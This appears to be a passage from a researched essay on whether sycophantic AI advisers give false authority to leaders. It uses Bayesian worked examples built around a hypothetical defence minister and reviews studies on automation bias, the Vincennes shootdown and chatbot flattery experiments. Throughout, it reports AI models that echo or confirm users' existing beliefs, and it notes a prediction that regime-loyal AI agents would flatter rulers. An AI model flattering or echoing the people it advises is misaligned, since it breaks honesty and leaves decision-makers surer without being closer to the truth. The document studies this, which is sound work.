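Leaders can also choose which machine they use. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider expects authoritarian rulers to replace generals they distrust with loyal AI agents. In her opinion piece *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, she predicts that agents designed to support a regime will flatter it even more than ordinary models do, but she gives no case of this happening.

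### What is a confirmation worth?

How far a confirmation should move the minister depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the confirmation is if an attack is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, is then one multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the minister is 70 per cent sure of an attack, which is odds of 7 to 3. She consults a simpler machine that answers only "attack" or "no attack" and is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. If its answer doesn't depend on her view and it uses evidence she hasn't seen, an answer of "attack" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Multiplying her odds by 4 gives 28 to 3, so she should now be about 90 per cent sure.

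Of 100 crises that look like this one to her, the neighbour attacks in 70 and is only exercising in 30. The honest machine answers "attack" in 56 of the 70 and in 6 of the 30. It therefore confirms her view 62 times and is right in 56 of them, or 90 per cent.

If the machine repeats her view half the time and does its own analysis the other half, it will confirm an attack in 63 of the 70 real cases (35 from repeating her view and 28 from its analysis) and in 18 of the 30 exercises (15 from repeating her view and 3 from mistakes in its analysis). The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the probability of an attack after a confirmation is 78 per cent.

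If the machine is unbiased but the aide runs it five times and shows her only one run that predicts an attack, the result is almost the same. When an attack is coming, at least one of the five runs will almost certainly predict it. When no attack is coming, the chance that at least one run wrongly predicts one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The ratio of the two probabilities is again about 1.5.

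In the last case, the machine's output only repeats that four brigades are at the border, which the minister had already taken into account when she arrived at 70 per cent. The brigades are there in all 100 crises, so the machine confirms her view in all 100, and the confirmation should not change her estimate.

| How the confirmation came about | Confirmations in 70 attacks | Confirmations in 30 exercises | Likelihood ratio | Warranted belief | False authority if she goes to 90% |
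|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent machine | 56 | 6 | 4 | 90% | none |
| Echoes her half the time | 63 | 18 | 1.5 | 78% | 12 points |
| One "attack" shown out of five runs | 70 | 20 | 1.5 | 78% | 12 points |
| Restates what she already counted | 70 | 30 | 1 | 70% | 20 points |

The minister sees the same word on the page in all four cases. False authority is the gap between 90 and the warranted figure, and she can't calculate it without knowing how the page was produced.

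The best-of-five case is more misleading than it looks if the other four runs all came out "no attack", because a minister who saw all five pages should lower the estimated chance of an attack to about 4 per cent. That figure assumes that the runs make their mistakes independently, but five runs of one model on the same images wouldn't. If the runs always gave the same answer, rerunning the machine would do no harm and one page would justify the full 90 per cent, but real runs fall somewhere between these two cases.

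When the echoing machine disagrees with the minister, it can't be echoing her, so it must have been doing its job. Its answer of "no attack" should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of an attack from 70 per cent to 37, as far as the same answer from the honest machine would.

An echo can most mislead a leader who leans one way but hasn't yet made up her mind. If she starts out 50 per cent sure, an honest confirmation would take her to 80 per cent and the half-echo should take her only to 60, a gap of 20 points. If she starts at 95 per cent, the gap is about 2 points, because she has little room left to move.

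A minister can also make the opposite mistake. If the machine is independent but she ignores it because she assumes computer results are always skewed to please someone, she stays at 70 when she should be at 90, which is 20 points too low.

All of these inputs are invented, and a Pander Score can't supply the real figure for "half the time", because it measures how far answers move, not how often they are echoes. In these sums, modest amounts of echo or selection remove most of a confirmation's value. A machine that echoes the minister half the time moves her confidence by 8 points, less than half of the 20 points from a machine that never echoes her.

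### Surer and no closer to the truth

The minister in the table gets a single answer, but in practice she could talk to the system for an hour. Batista and Griffiths worked out what should happen in a conversation that long. They are the Princeton researchers who, as Marcus reported, distinguish sycophancy from hallucination.

In their model, a person has seen some evidence and assigns a probability to each of several possible explanations. She picks one and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores her choice and gives her another example of how the world really works. She updates by Bayes' rule, and over many rounds she closes in on the true explanation, as long as it is among those she is considering. A sycophantic chatbot gives her an example of what she would expect to see if her own explanation were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as fresh evidence and updates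 in the same way.

Across many such people, the average belief is the same after a round with the sycophantic chatbot as it was before. But anyone who sticks with one explanation keeps getting examples that fit it, and becomes more and more certain. If 100 ministers are each 70 per cent sure of an attack, about 70 will tell the chatbot "attack" and about 30 will tell it "exercise". By the end, the first group is certain of an attack and the second is certain of an exercise. The average is still 70 per cent, and the ministers would have ended up with the same beliefs whether or not the neighbour was really about to attack.

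This can happen without confirmation bias. The ministers' only mistake is to think the examples come from the world when they come from their own guess. The model assumes that people choose which explanation to mention at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is. But a real minister who is 70 per cent sure of an attack will nearly always mention the attack. Almost all 100 would then end up certain of it, and the average would rise too. The model therefore probably understates the danger for people who lead with their favourite theory.

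Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even, though most people first think of something like "going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants wrote down their guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and then got another sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

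Every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule, but the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions for choosing sequences between groups. To someone who had guessed "going up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one might show 2, 8, 14. Another group got random even numbers from a list, whatever they had guessed. A default group got GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose.

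| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People with the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who got random numbers. Although nobody had told the default chatbot to flatter anyone, its users' discovery rate and confidence were statistically indistinguishable from those of people whose chatbot had been told to confirm their guesses.

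The default chatbot's users, though, ended up only 5 points more confident than they began. The large differences arose because the other groups saw sequences that contradicted their first guess and lost confidence in it. The main harm was that the default chatbot's users kept a confidence they ought to have lost. Similarly, the minister was already leaning towards an attack and never had to look at a page about field hospitals.

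A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking enthusiastically but not told which numbers to show. Of these people, 11.8 per cent found the rule, slightly more than with the default chatbot. That difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that a warm tone made people less likely to find the rule. The numbers people saw seem to have mattered more than the chatbot's tone, so a ministry that made its system sound cold and formal might not have fixed much.

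Some of the numbers are less reliable than others. The difference in how often people found the rule with the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was small enough to be due to chance. More people dropped out before giving a final rating in the random group (16 per cent) than in the confirming group (2 per cent), which could have distorted the comparison of confidence. Even with random numbers, seven people in ten never found the rule.

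The experiment took a typical participant five and a half minutes and paid $1.10. A few agreeable examples might hardly move a minister who has held her view for weeks and whose career depends on it. Batista and Griffiths raise this possibility, but they also suggest the effect could be stronger in politics, where developers have worked hard to train models not to give offence. All the participants knew they were dealing with an AI, and no group got the same sequences from a person, so the experiment can't show whether the confirming examples would have been less effective coming from a colleague.

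## Do people follow machines, or mainly machines that agree with them?

Automation bias would lead the minister to follow her system whatever figure it gave. With selective adherence, she would follow it only when the figure matched what she already believed. Psychologists have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, while researchers in public administration have looked for selective adherence among citizens and civil servants, and the two groups have reached rather different answers.

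### Errors in the cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier studied what happens when computers take over part of a pilot's work. The aviation industry hoped this would reduce human error, but Skitka and Mosier suspected it would also create new errors. In 1999 they and Mark Burdick of NASA published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment.

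Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They steered with a joystick to stay on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and there were 100 of these events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

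The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events overlooked when the aid missed them (out of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | no aid to follow |
| Correct responses to all events (out of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when it was right 94 per cent of the time. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still did better overall, because it was usually right.

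Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of a fire. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, though they wrote afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions also tended to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had never appeared.

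Later research suggests that automation bias isn't limited to aircraft. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found it in several fields. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues reported that radiologists of all experience levels read mammograms less accurately when a computer gave them wrong suggestions. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, so building better software may not solve the problem.

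### Did they distrust the gauges or never look?

A student who followed a wrong instruction may have seen the gauge and believed the computer instead, or may not have looked at the gauge at all. In the minister's case, an adviser in the room has the contrary evidence, because he knows about the field hospitals. He can help by speaking up if people just fail to look at other evidence, but he can't do much if they believe computers over everything else.

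Skitka tested this by asking 70 other students to imagine flying a twin-engine airliner with one damaged engine. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students saw both readings and how reliable each source was, then chose which engine to shut down. They mostly went with the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, they had no significant preference for the computer. A similar test with 69 students and an overheating car also found no average bias towards the computer.

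So the wrong instructions in the simulator probably worked because busy people didn't check them. In a review of errors people make with computer alerts, Alberdi warns that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes and lead to remedies that miss some of them. A second person doesn't necessarily help. When Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, the extra crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. The minister's adviser is much more useful for bringing evidence that isn't on the page than he would be as a second reader of it.

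Some students in the airliner test consistently leaned towards the computer, while others leaned towards the gauges. Those who leaned towards the computer tended to be more closed-minded, though the link was weak.

The cockpit experiments are limited evidence about false authority. No human co-pilot gave the same wrong instructions, so the results don't show whether students would have followed a person just as readily. The students also had no opinion about the gauges beforehand, so the aid had no existing belief to confirm.

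### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) dealt with both omissions in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They asked people to imagine sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

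The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation, so anyone who followed the score had to overrule the personnel officer.

In February 2020, 605 members of the public took part in the first experiment. Of those who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, 11.5 per cent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9 per cent of those who thought the scores came from consultants. About four in five people in each group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation. There was no sign of automation bias, and little sign that anyone believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy.

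The second experiment, a month later, had 904 participants and again showed no significant difference between the algorithm (10.8 per cent) and the consultants (9.5 per cent). This time, some participants saw three typically Dutch surnames, while for others the teacher with the lowest score was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background, who often face negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow a low score more readily when it fitted the stereotype.

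They also expected this effect to be stronger when the score came from an algorithm. They reasoned that because an algorithm looks neutral, people might feel permitted by its score to act on a prejudice they would otherwise hesitate to act on. The worry about leaders is very close to this, with a belief about a neighbour's army in place of the prejudice.

The test used the 792 participants of Dutch descent. The table gives the share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

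| Source of the score | Teacher had a Dutch surname | Teacher was called El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Both groups together | 8.6% | 12.3% |

In the two groups combined, people did follow the score more often against El Amrani (47 of 383, compared with 35 of 409), but the evidence is thin. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.04, compared with 0.08 on the usual two-sided test). The researchers had registered that direction in advance, which makes the one-sided test more defensible.

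The prediction about algorithms failed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people adhered selectively to both kinds of advice, because the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance. But nearly all of the effect came from people who thought they were reading consultants' scores. Among those who thought the scores came from an algorithm, the name made a difference of one percentage point. The experiment was too small to measure the difference between the groups well, so it doesn't show that algorithms make people less prejudiced. The results do make it unlikely that the algorithm's neutral appearance greatly increased selective adherence, though a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

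### After the scandal

The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government. Tax officials had used a learning algorithm to pick out risky applications for childcare benefit, and nationality was one of the factors it used. Officials then checked the flagged applications by hand, which should have caught the algorithm's mistakes. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selections and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. The algorithm's output matched a common prejudice, and the officials who checked it were apparently not inclined to question it.

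The civil servants in the experiment behaved differently. Only 4.8 per cent of them followed the lowest score when it came from the algorithm, against 8.6 per cent when it came from the consultants. They were also less likely to act on a low score against El Amrani (5.0 per cent) than against a teacher with a Dutch surname (8.3 per cent). Both differences were statistically significant, and both were the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

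Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most likely explanation. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the figures were closer, at 6.9 per cent for the algorithm and 8.8 per cent for the consultants, and the difference was no longer significant. That is decent evidence that the scandal caused the distrust of the algorithm.

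The reason the civil servants favoured El Amrani is less clear. They may really have become more alert to discrimination. But they answered through a government-linked panel just after a national scandal about discrimination by officials, so some may have wanted to look fair, even though the survey was anonymous. Civil service training might also reduce prejudice, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other research has found discrimination among highly educated professionals.

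Across the three experiments, 2,854 people showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Selective adherence appeared once, weakly, and then reversed. If the scandal caused the reversal, publicity about a particular bias can suppress selective adherence, at least for a while.

A surname is also a crude substitute for a leader's belief. The researchers assumed that their participants held the stereotype, and no participant had staked their reputation on El Amrani being a bad teacher. The minister has believed for weeks that an attack is coming, and she may have told half the cabinet. She could well be much more selective about which advice she follows than a survey participant, though the Dutch results can't show by how much.

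### Judges, and a disagreement between the experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite research by Stevenson on real court decisions in Kentucky, where a 2011 reform made risk scores a compulsory part of deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. At first judges released more people, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one. Court records can't rule out that the judges knew of other differences between the cases. But in experiments by Green and Chen, ordinary people also gave more weight to a score when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

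These results suggest that people were selective, but they don't show that the machine made anyone more selective, because the comparison was with no advice. A human expert's risk score might have had the same effect.

Other studies have found more trust in algorithms. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward reported in 2022 that people trusted an algorithm's risk assessments more than a human expert's, even after reading that algorithms did no better than untrained people. Kahn and colleagues found that, in a target-identification test, US Military Academy cadets' trust in algorithms was better calibrated than the public's.

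There are two possible explanations for why the students in the simulator followed the aid so often when the Dutch participants mostly ignored the score, and both could be true. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in aviation are used to reliable automation, whereas most of their participants had little experience of algorithms in government. If they are right, deference will grow as officials get used to AI that usually works. Skitka's simulator experiment suggests that people defer less when they can check the machine against other evidence and have nothing else to do. The Dutch participants saw the score and the evaluation side by side in one table, with no other task, and the students who compared the computer with the gauges under those conditions showed no overall bias either. If this explanation is right, the minister's deference will depend on what else is on the page and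 whether she has time to read it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* puts the death toll at 290. The ship had Aegis, a computerised combat system that can track many targets at once.

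Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) doesn't support this account. In his comments on the findings, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and that people still had to judge this. The system did have the plane's correct altitude and the code from its transponder, the radio device that helps others to identify an aircraft.

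The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both military and civilian aircraft used, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. About three minutes after the ship detected the plane, an operator reported a code that Iranian F-14s used. The investigators think he had left his equipment set to receive signals from around the airfield and had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never attached that code to the airliner. It continued to show a different code, of a kind that airliners use and military aircraft can also use.

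From then on several of the crew were convinced that they were dealing with an F-14. As it approached, an operator announced again and again that it was losing altitude and gaining speed, as if to attack. The recorded data and the crew's later testimony are hard to reconcile:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the recorded data | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
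| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The plane never descended until the missiles hit it. The operator's screen would have shown it climbing, and so would the senior air-defence officer's display. The officer passed the warnings to the captain without checking. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that data meant nothing to him at that point.

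A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who helped the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts whatever doesn't fit. If they were right, the crew accepted one stray code that pointed to an F-14 but misread a continuous record of altitude that pointed away from an attack.

Simpler explanations could account for part of this. The operator may have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Three others supported his account of a descent, but Crowe couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently. One crew member correctly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner was at that height about half a minute after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

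Captain Rogers, who gave the order to fire, relied on trusted colleagues for the plane's altitude and didn't reject the machine's reading himself. The large screens in front of him couldn't display altitude as it changed, and he was busy with the gunboats. When an officer jumped up and said that the plane might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the American commander for the region, thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the matter.

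A second American warship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same plane. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the plane wasn't a threat, even though his ship had heard the Vincennes report it as an F-14. Staying calm was easier for him because the plane wasn't heading for his ship.

Some automation bias might have helped the crew of the Vincennes report the plane's altitude correctly. Their screens showed the plane climbing, and if they had believed the screens, they would have told the captain so.

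### A leader who has already made up her mind

General deference is well supported in settings such as cockpits, where people are busy, the machine is usually right and they would have to look for contrary evidence themselves. There is much less support for it when someone has already shown them that evidence. The evidence for selective adherence comes from more varied settings, but much of it concerns race, the Dutch effect was small, and civil servants showed the opposite pattern. Selective adherence still seems the better guide for a leader who has a settled view and knows what the other side thinks, though not by much.

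The two habits would affect a minister differently over time. Suppose she is 70 per cent sure of an attack and reads four pages from an unbiased machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, each page based on separate evidence. Two pages read "attack" and two read "no attack". Each "attack" should multiply her odds by 4 and each "no attack" should divide them by 4, so a fair reader would still be 70 per cent sure after all four. A minister who always defers to the machine would believe whichever page she read last.

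A minister who starts out 70 per cent sure, accepts the two welcome pages and ignores the two unwelcome ones ends up 97 per cent sure (7/3 × 4 × 4, or odds of about 37 to 1). If she gives the unwelcome pages half their weight, so that each one halves her odds, she still ends up 90 per cent sure. The four pages cancel out, so giving them all full weight would have left her at 70 per cent.

The second Dutch experiment suggests that she would treat a consultant's report that she welcomed in much the same way. If so, the machine's apparent objectivity isn't what misled her. The machine could still make things worse, because it can produce another page in ten minutes, which gives a selective reader more to choose from.

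Deference and selectivity may also work together. The students in the simulator seem to have gone wrong because they didn't look at the gauges. A minister who expects an attack has little reason to open the folder of satellite images if the machine puts the chance at 85 per cent, but she would probably open it at once if the figure were 15. She would then find the flaws in unwelcome reports and miss them in welcome ones, while believing that she checks the machine's work. None of these experiments recorded how often people checked welcome outputs compared with unwelcome ones, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

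## Does agreement from an AI make people surer than agreement from a person?

A machine is more dangerous than a person to a leader who trusts advice selectively only if its agreement makes her surer than the same agreement from a person would. One way to test this is to show readers the same agreeing reply, tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did, and ask how sure they are.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran this experiment as part of a larger study of AI advice about people's private lives. They first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models' advice endorsed what users had done or wanted to do 49 per cent more often. Some of the test cases came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. In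 2,000 posts where voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

### One reply with two labels

In the experiment with labels, 801 people in the United States imagined being the writer in one of four of these disputes. Each read one reply, which either took their side or said, as the forum had, that they were in the wrong. Some were told that the reply came from another person, and others that it came from an AI system. In fact an AI had written every reply, and the wording was the same under both labels. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

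People who read an agreeing reply rated themselves about 1.5 points more in the right than people who read a disagreeing one, and about a point less willing to make amends. Labeling the reply as an AI's or a person's made no significant difference to either rating, and agreement had about the same effect under both labels.

The label did affect what people thought of the adviser. They rated the replies higher when they thought a person had written them, and said they would be more likely to return for advice. They also trusted a human adviser's competence more, and especially its integrity, where the gap was 1.09 points. Although people trusted the AI less, its agreement influenced them just as much.

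If a machine's apparent neutrality gave its agreement extra force, the AI label should have made agreement more effective, but it didn't. With only about 200 people in each of the four groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by Gallegos and colleagues that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. This suggests that a label won't put readers on their guard, but it doesn't show whether a label can make a message more persuasive, which is the concern with leaders.

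Logg and colleagues did find that people guessing a stranger's weight gained more confidence from advice labelled as an algorithm's than from advice labelled as a person's. The results may differ because few people would think of a quarrel with a flatmate as a job for a machine. An invasion forecast based on satellite images is closer to such a job, so the experiment on quarrels may understate the label's effect in a ministry.

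### The people who found the adviser objective

Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Agreement had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unit of perceived objectivity widened the gap between agreeing and disagreeing replies by 0.72 points for feeling in the right and 0.52 points for willingness to make amends. This looks very much like the worry that a machine's apparent objectivity can lend false authority to what leaders already believe.

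But the researchers only measured how objective participants thought the adviser was, whereas they assigned the replies and labels at random. Participants may have judged the adviser's objectivity after the reply had already influenced them. People have a reason to call an adviser objective if they find its reply convincing, and biased if they don't.

An invented example shows how this could produce the same result. Suppose everyone starts at 4 on the seven-point scale. Half of them accept whatever reply they get, moving up to 6 if it agrees with them and down to 2 if it doesn't, and then call the adviser objective. The other half stay at 4 and call the adviser biased. The gap between agreement and disagreement is then 4 points among people who called the adviser objective and zero among those who called it biased. A statistician would report that perceived objectivity greatly strengthens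 the effect of agreement, although it had no effect on anybody.

There is some sign that this happened. Participants often described models that had merely echoed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreement did more to convince people they were in the right if they had a positive attitude to AI in general. This result is a little harder to explain away, because a single reply is less likely to have created a general attitude to AI than an opinion about the adviser who wrote it. However, people who like AI may differ from others in many ways, and liking AI is not the same as thinking it neutral.

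If perceived objectivity makes agreement more convincing, it is puzzling that the AI label had no effect. The label may have made the adviser seem more objective but less trustworthy, so that the two effects cancelled out, or people may not see AI as an authority on quarrels. To separate these explanations, a study would have to vary perceived objectivity directly, for instance by telling half of the readers that the adviser had no information about their views and the other half that it had been instructed to be supportive.

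### Agreement that looks unbiased

Political arguments show more clearly that people judge an adviser's neutrality by whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some discussed gun control with the model after it had been instructed to validate their opinion, some after it had been instructed to question it, and some with no instructions given to the model. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

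Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot raised people's certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made their attitudes 2.68 points more extreme. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which the researchers hadn't expected.

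Accounts differ on how reliably the questioning chatbot worked. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbot reduced both extremity and certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann are more cautious, writing that models told to agree or to disagree "sometimes" shifted people's attitudes. The paper was still a preprint in January 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed. The evidence for the validating chatbot's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for the questioning chatbot's effect on certainty, though neither effect is large.

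People saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased, though the chatbots' instructions were equally one-sided. Agreement seems to have created the impression of neutrality, whereas the usual worry is that a leader believes a machine when it agrees with her because she already thinks it is neutral. People might well judge a human analyst in the same way. Rathje and colleagues didn't include human advisers for comparison, so their results don't show whether people do this more with machines.

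People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In a test reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones, a very large difference. But people can notice that a chatbot is eager to please and still think it is fair about gun control, because judging its manners is different from judging its facts.

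*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites more encouraging research from 2025, which found that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resist less when a chatbot presents an opposing view. This can fit with the gun control results, because a chatbot that disagrees with you may look more biased than one that agrees, but fairer than a political opponent making the same argument. If so, a machine's reputation for neutrality could also make leaders more willing to consider an unwelcome forecast.

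Being objective doesn't necessarily earn trust, though. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and change its position only if the user offered new evidence or a good reason. In separate tests in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, this version ended up right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions, and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. But participants trusted it less than the ordinary model (3.7 out of 5, against 4.3) and found it less respectful. Its instructions may have changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, so people might have trusted an equally firm but more polite model.

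Naveed and Fain found less difference in how sure people became. Confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the rise didn't differ significantly between the versions. Confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version, 10 per cent with the most sycophantic version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one. The gap between the objective and ordinary versions suggests that a frank adviser sometimes makes people think again, but confidence also fell more often with the sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, and the overall difference in these rates narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

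### A flatterer that moderated people's choices

Most of these experiments measured feelings and opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann looked at decisions, and got a result that few of their colleagues expected.

In an experiment in March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists often use. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and shares, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated an ordinary commercial product. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

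The ordinary version was already sycophantic. It agreed with people and flattered them in all 30 tasks, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the side they leaned towards.

To see how this affected decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher answer in each task with those who leaned towards a lower one. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the two groups' final choices should be further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

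| | Considerations that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' final choices |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 standard deviations |
| Chatbot told to build confidence | 77% | 1.00 standard deviations |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Each group moved roughly half that distance towards the other. The estimated effect was a narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks. Some of the narrowing may be an artefact of three tasks with only two options, where a person who wavers can only move towards the other side. When the researchers used people's confidence in their choices for those tasks instead of the choices themselves, the overall effect fell to 0.13.

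With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as it would have been with no chatbot. Sycophancy did push people in the direction critics fear, but only enough to cancel the benefit of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann had described the tasks to 249 researchers and asked what they expected. About 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 per cent wrongly predicted that the gap would widen. The many essays that warn about AI and overconfident commanders rely on the same intuition that misled most of these researchers.

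Their explanation is that an agreeable chatbot still tells people things they hadn't thought of. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, and a person leaning one way is more likely to have overlooked a point on the other side. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller.

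After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were nevertheless more certain that their final choice was right, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. At least some of that confidence was justified, since their answers had improved. They did not become significantly surer of the side they had first leaned towards. The minister, for example, might go into the conversation ready to mobilise the whole army and come out in favour of calling up two brigades, surer of the second plan than she had been of the first.

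The more sycophantic chatbot is more worrying because it raised people's certainty further than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. False authority would produce this pattern. But Conlon and Schwardmann did not compare the chatbot with a human adviser who made the same points, so the pattern may have nothing to do with the adviser being a machine.

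### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies' findings differ in large part because they used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that agreed with replies that disagreed, so their 1.5-point gap includes any confidence people lost when the reply disagreed with them. They also considered using neutral replies, but readers often took these as implicit agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one because agreement and challenge may each have a separate effect.

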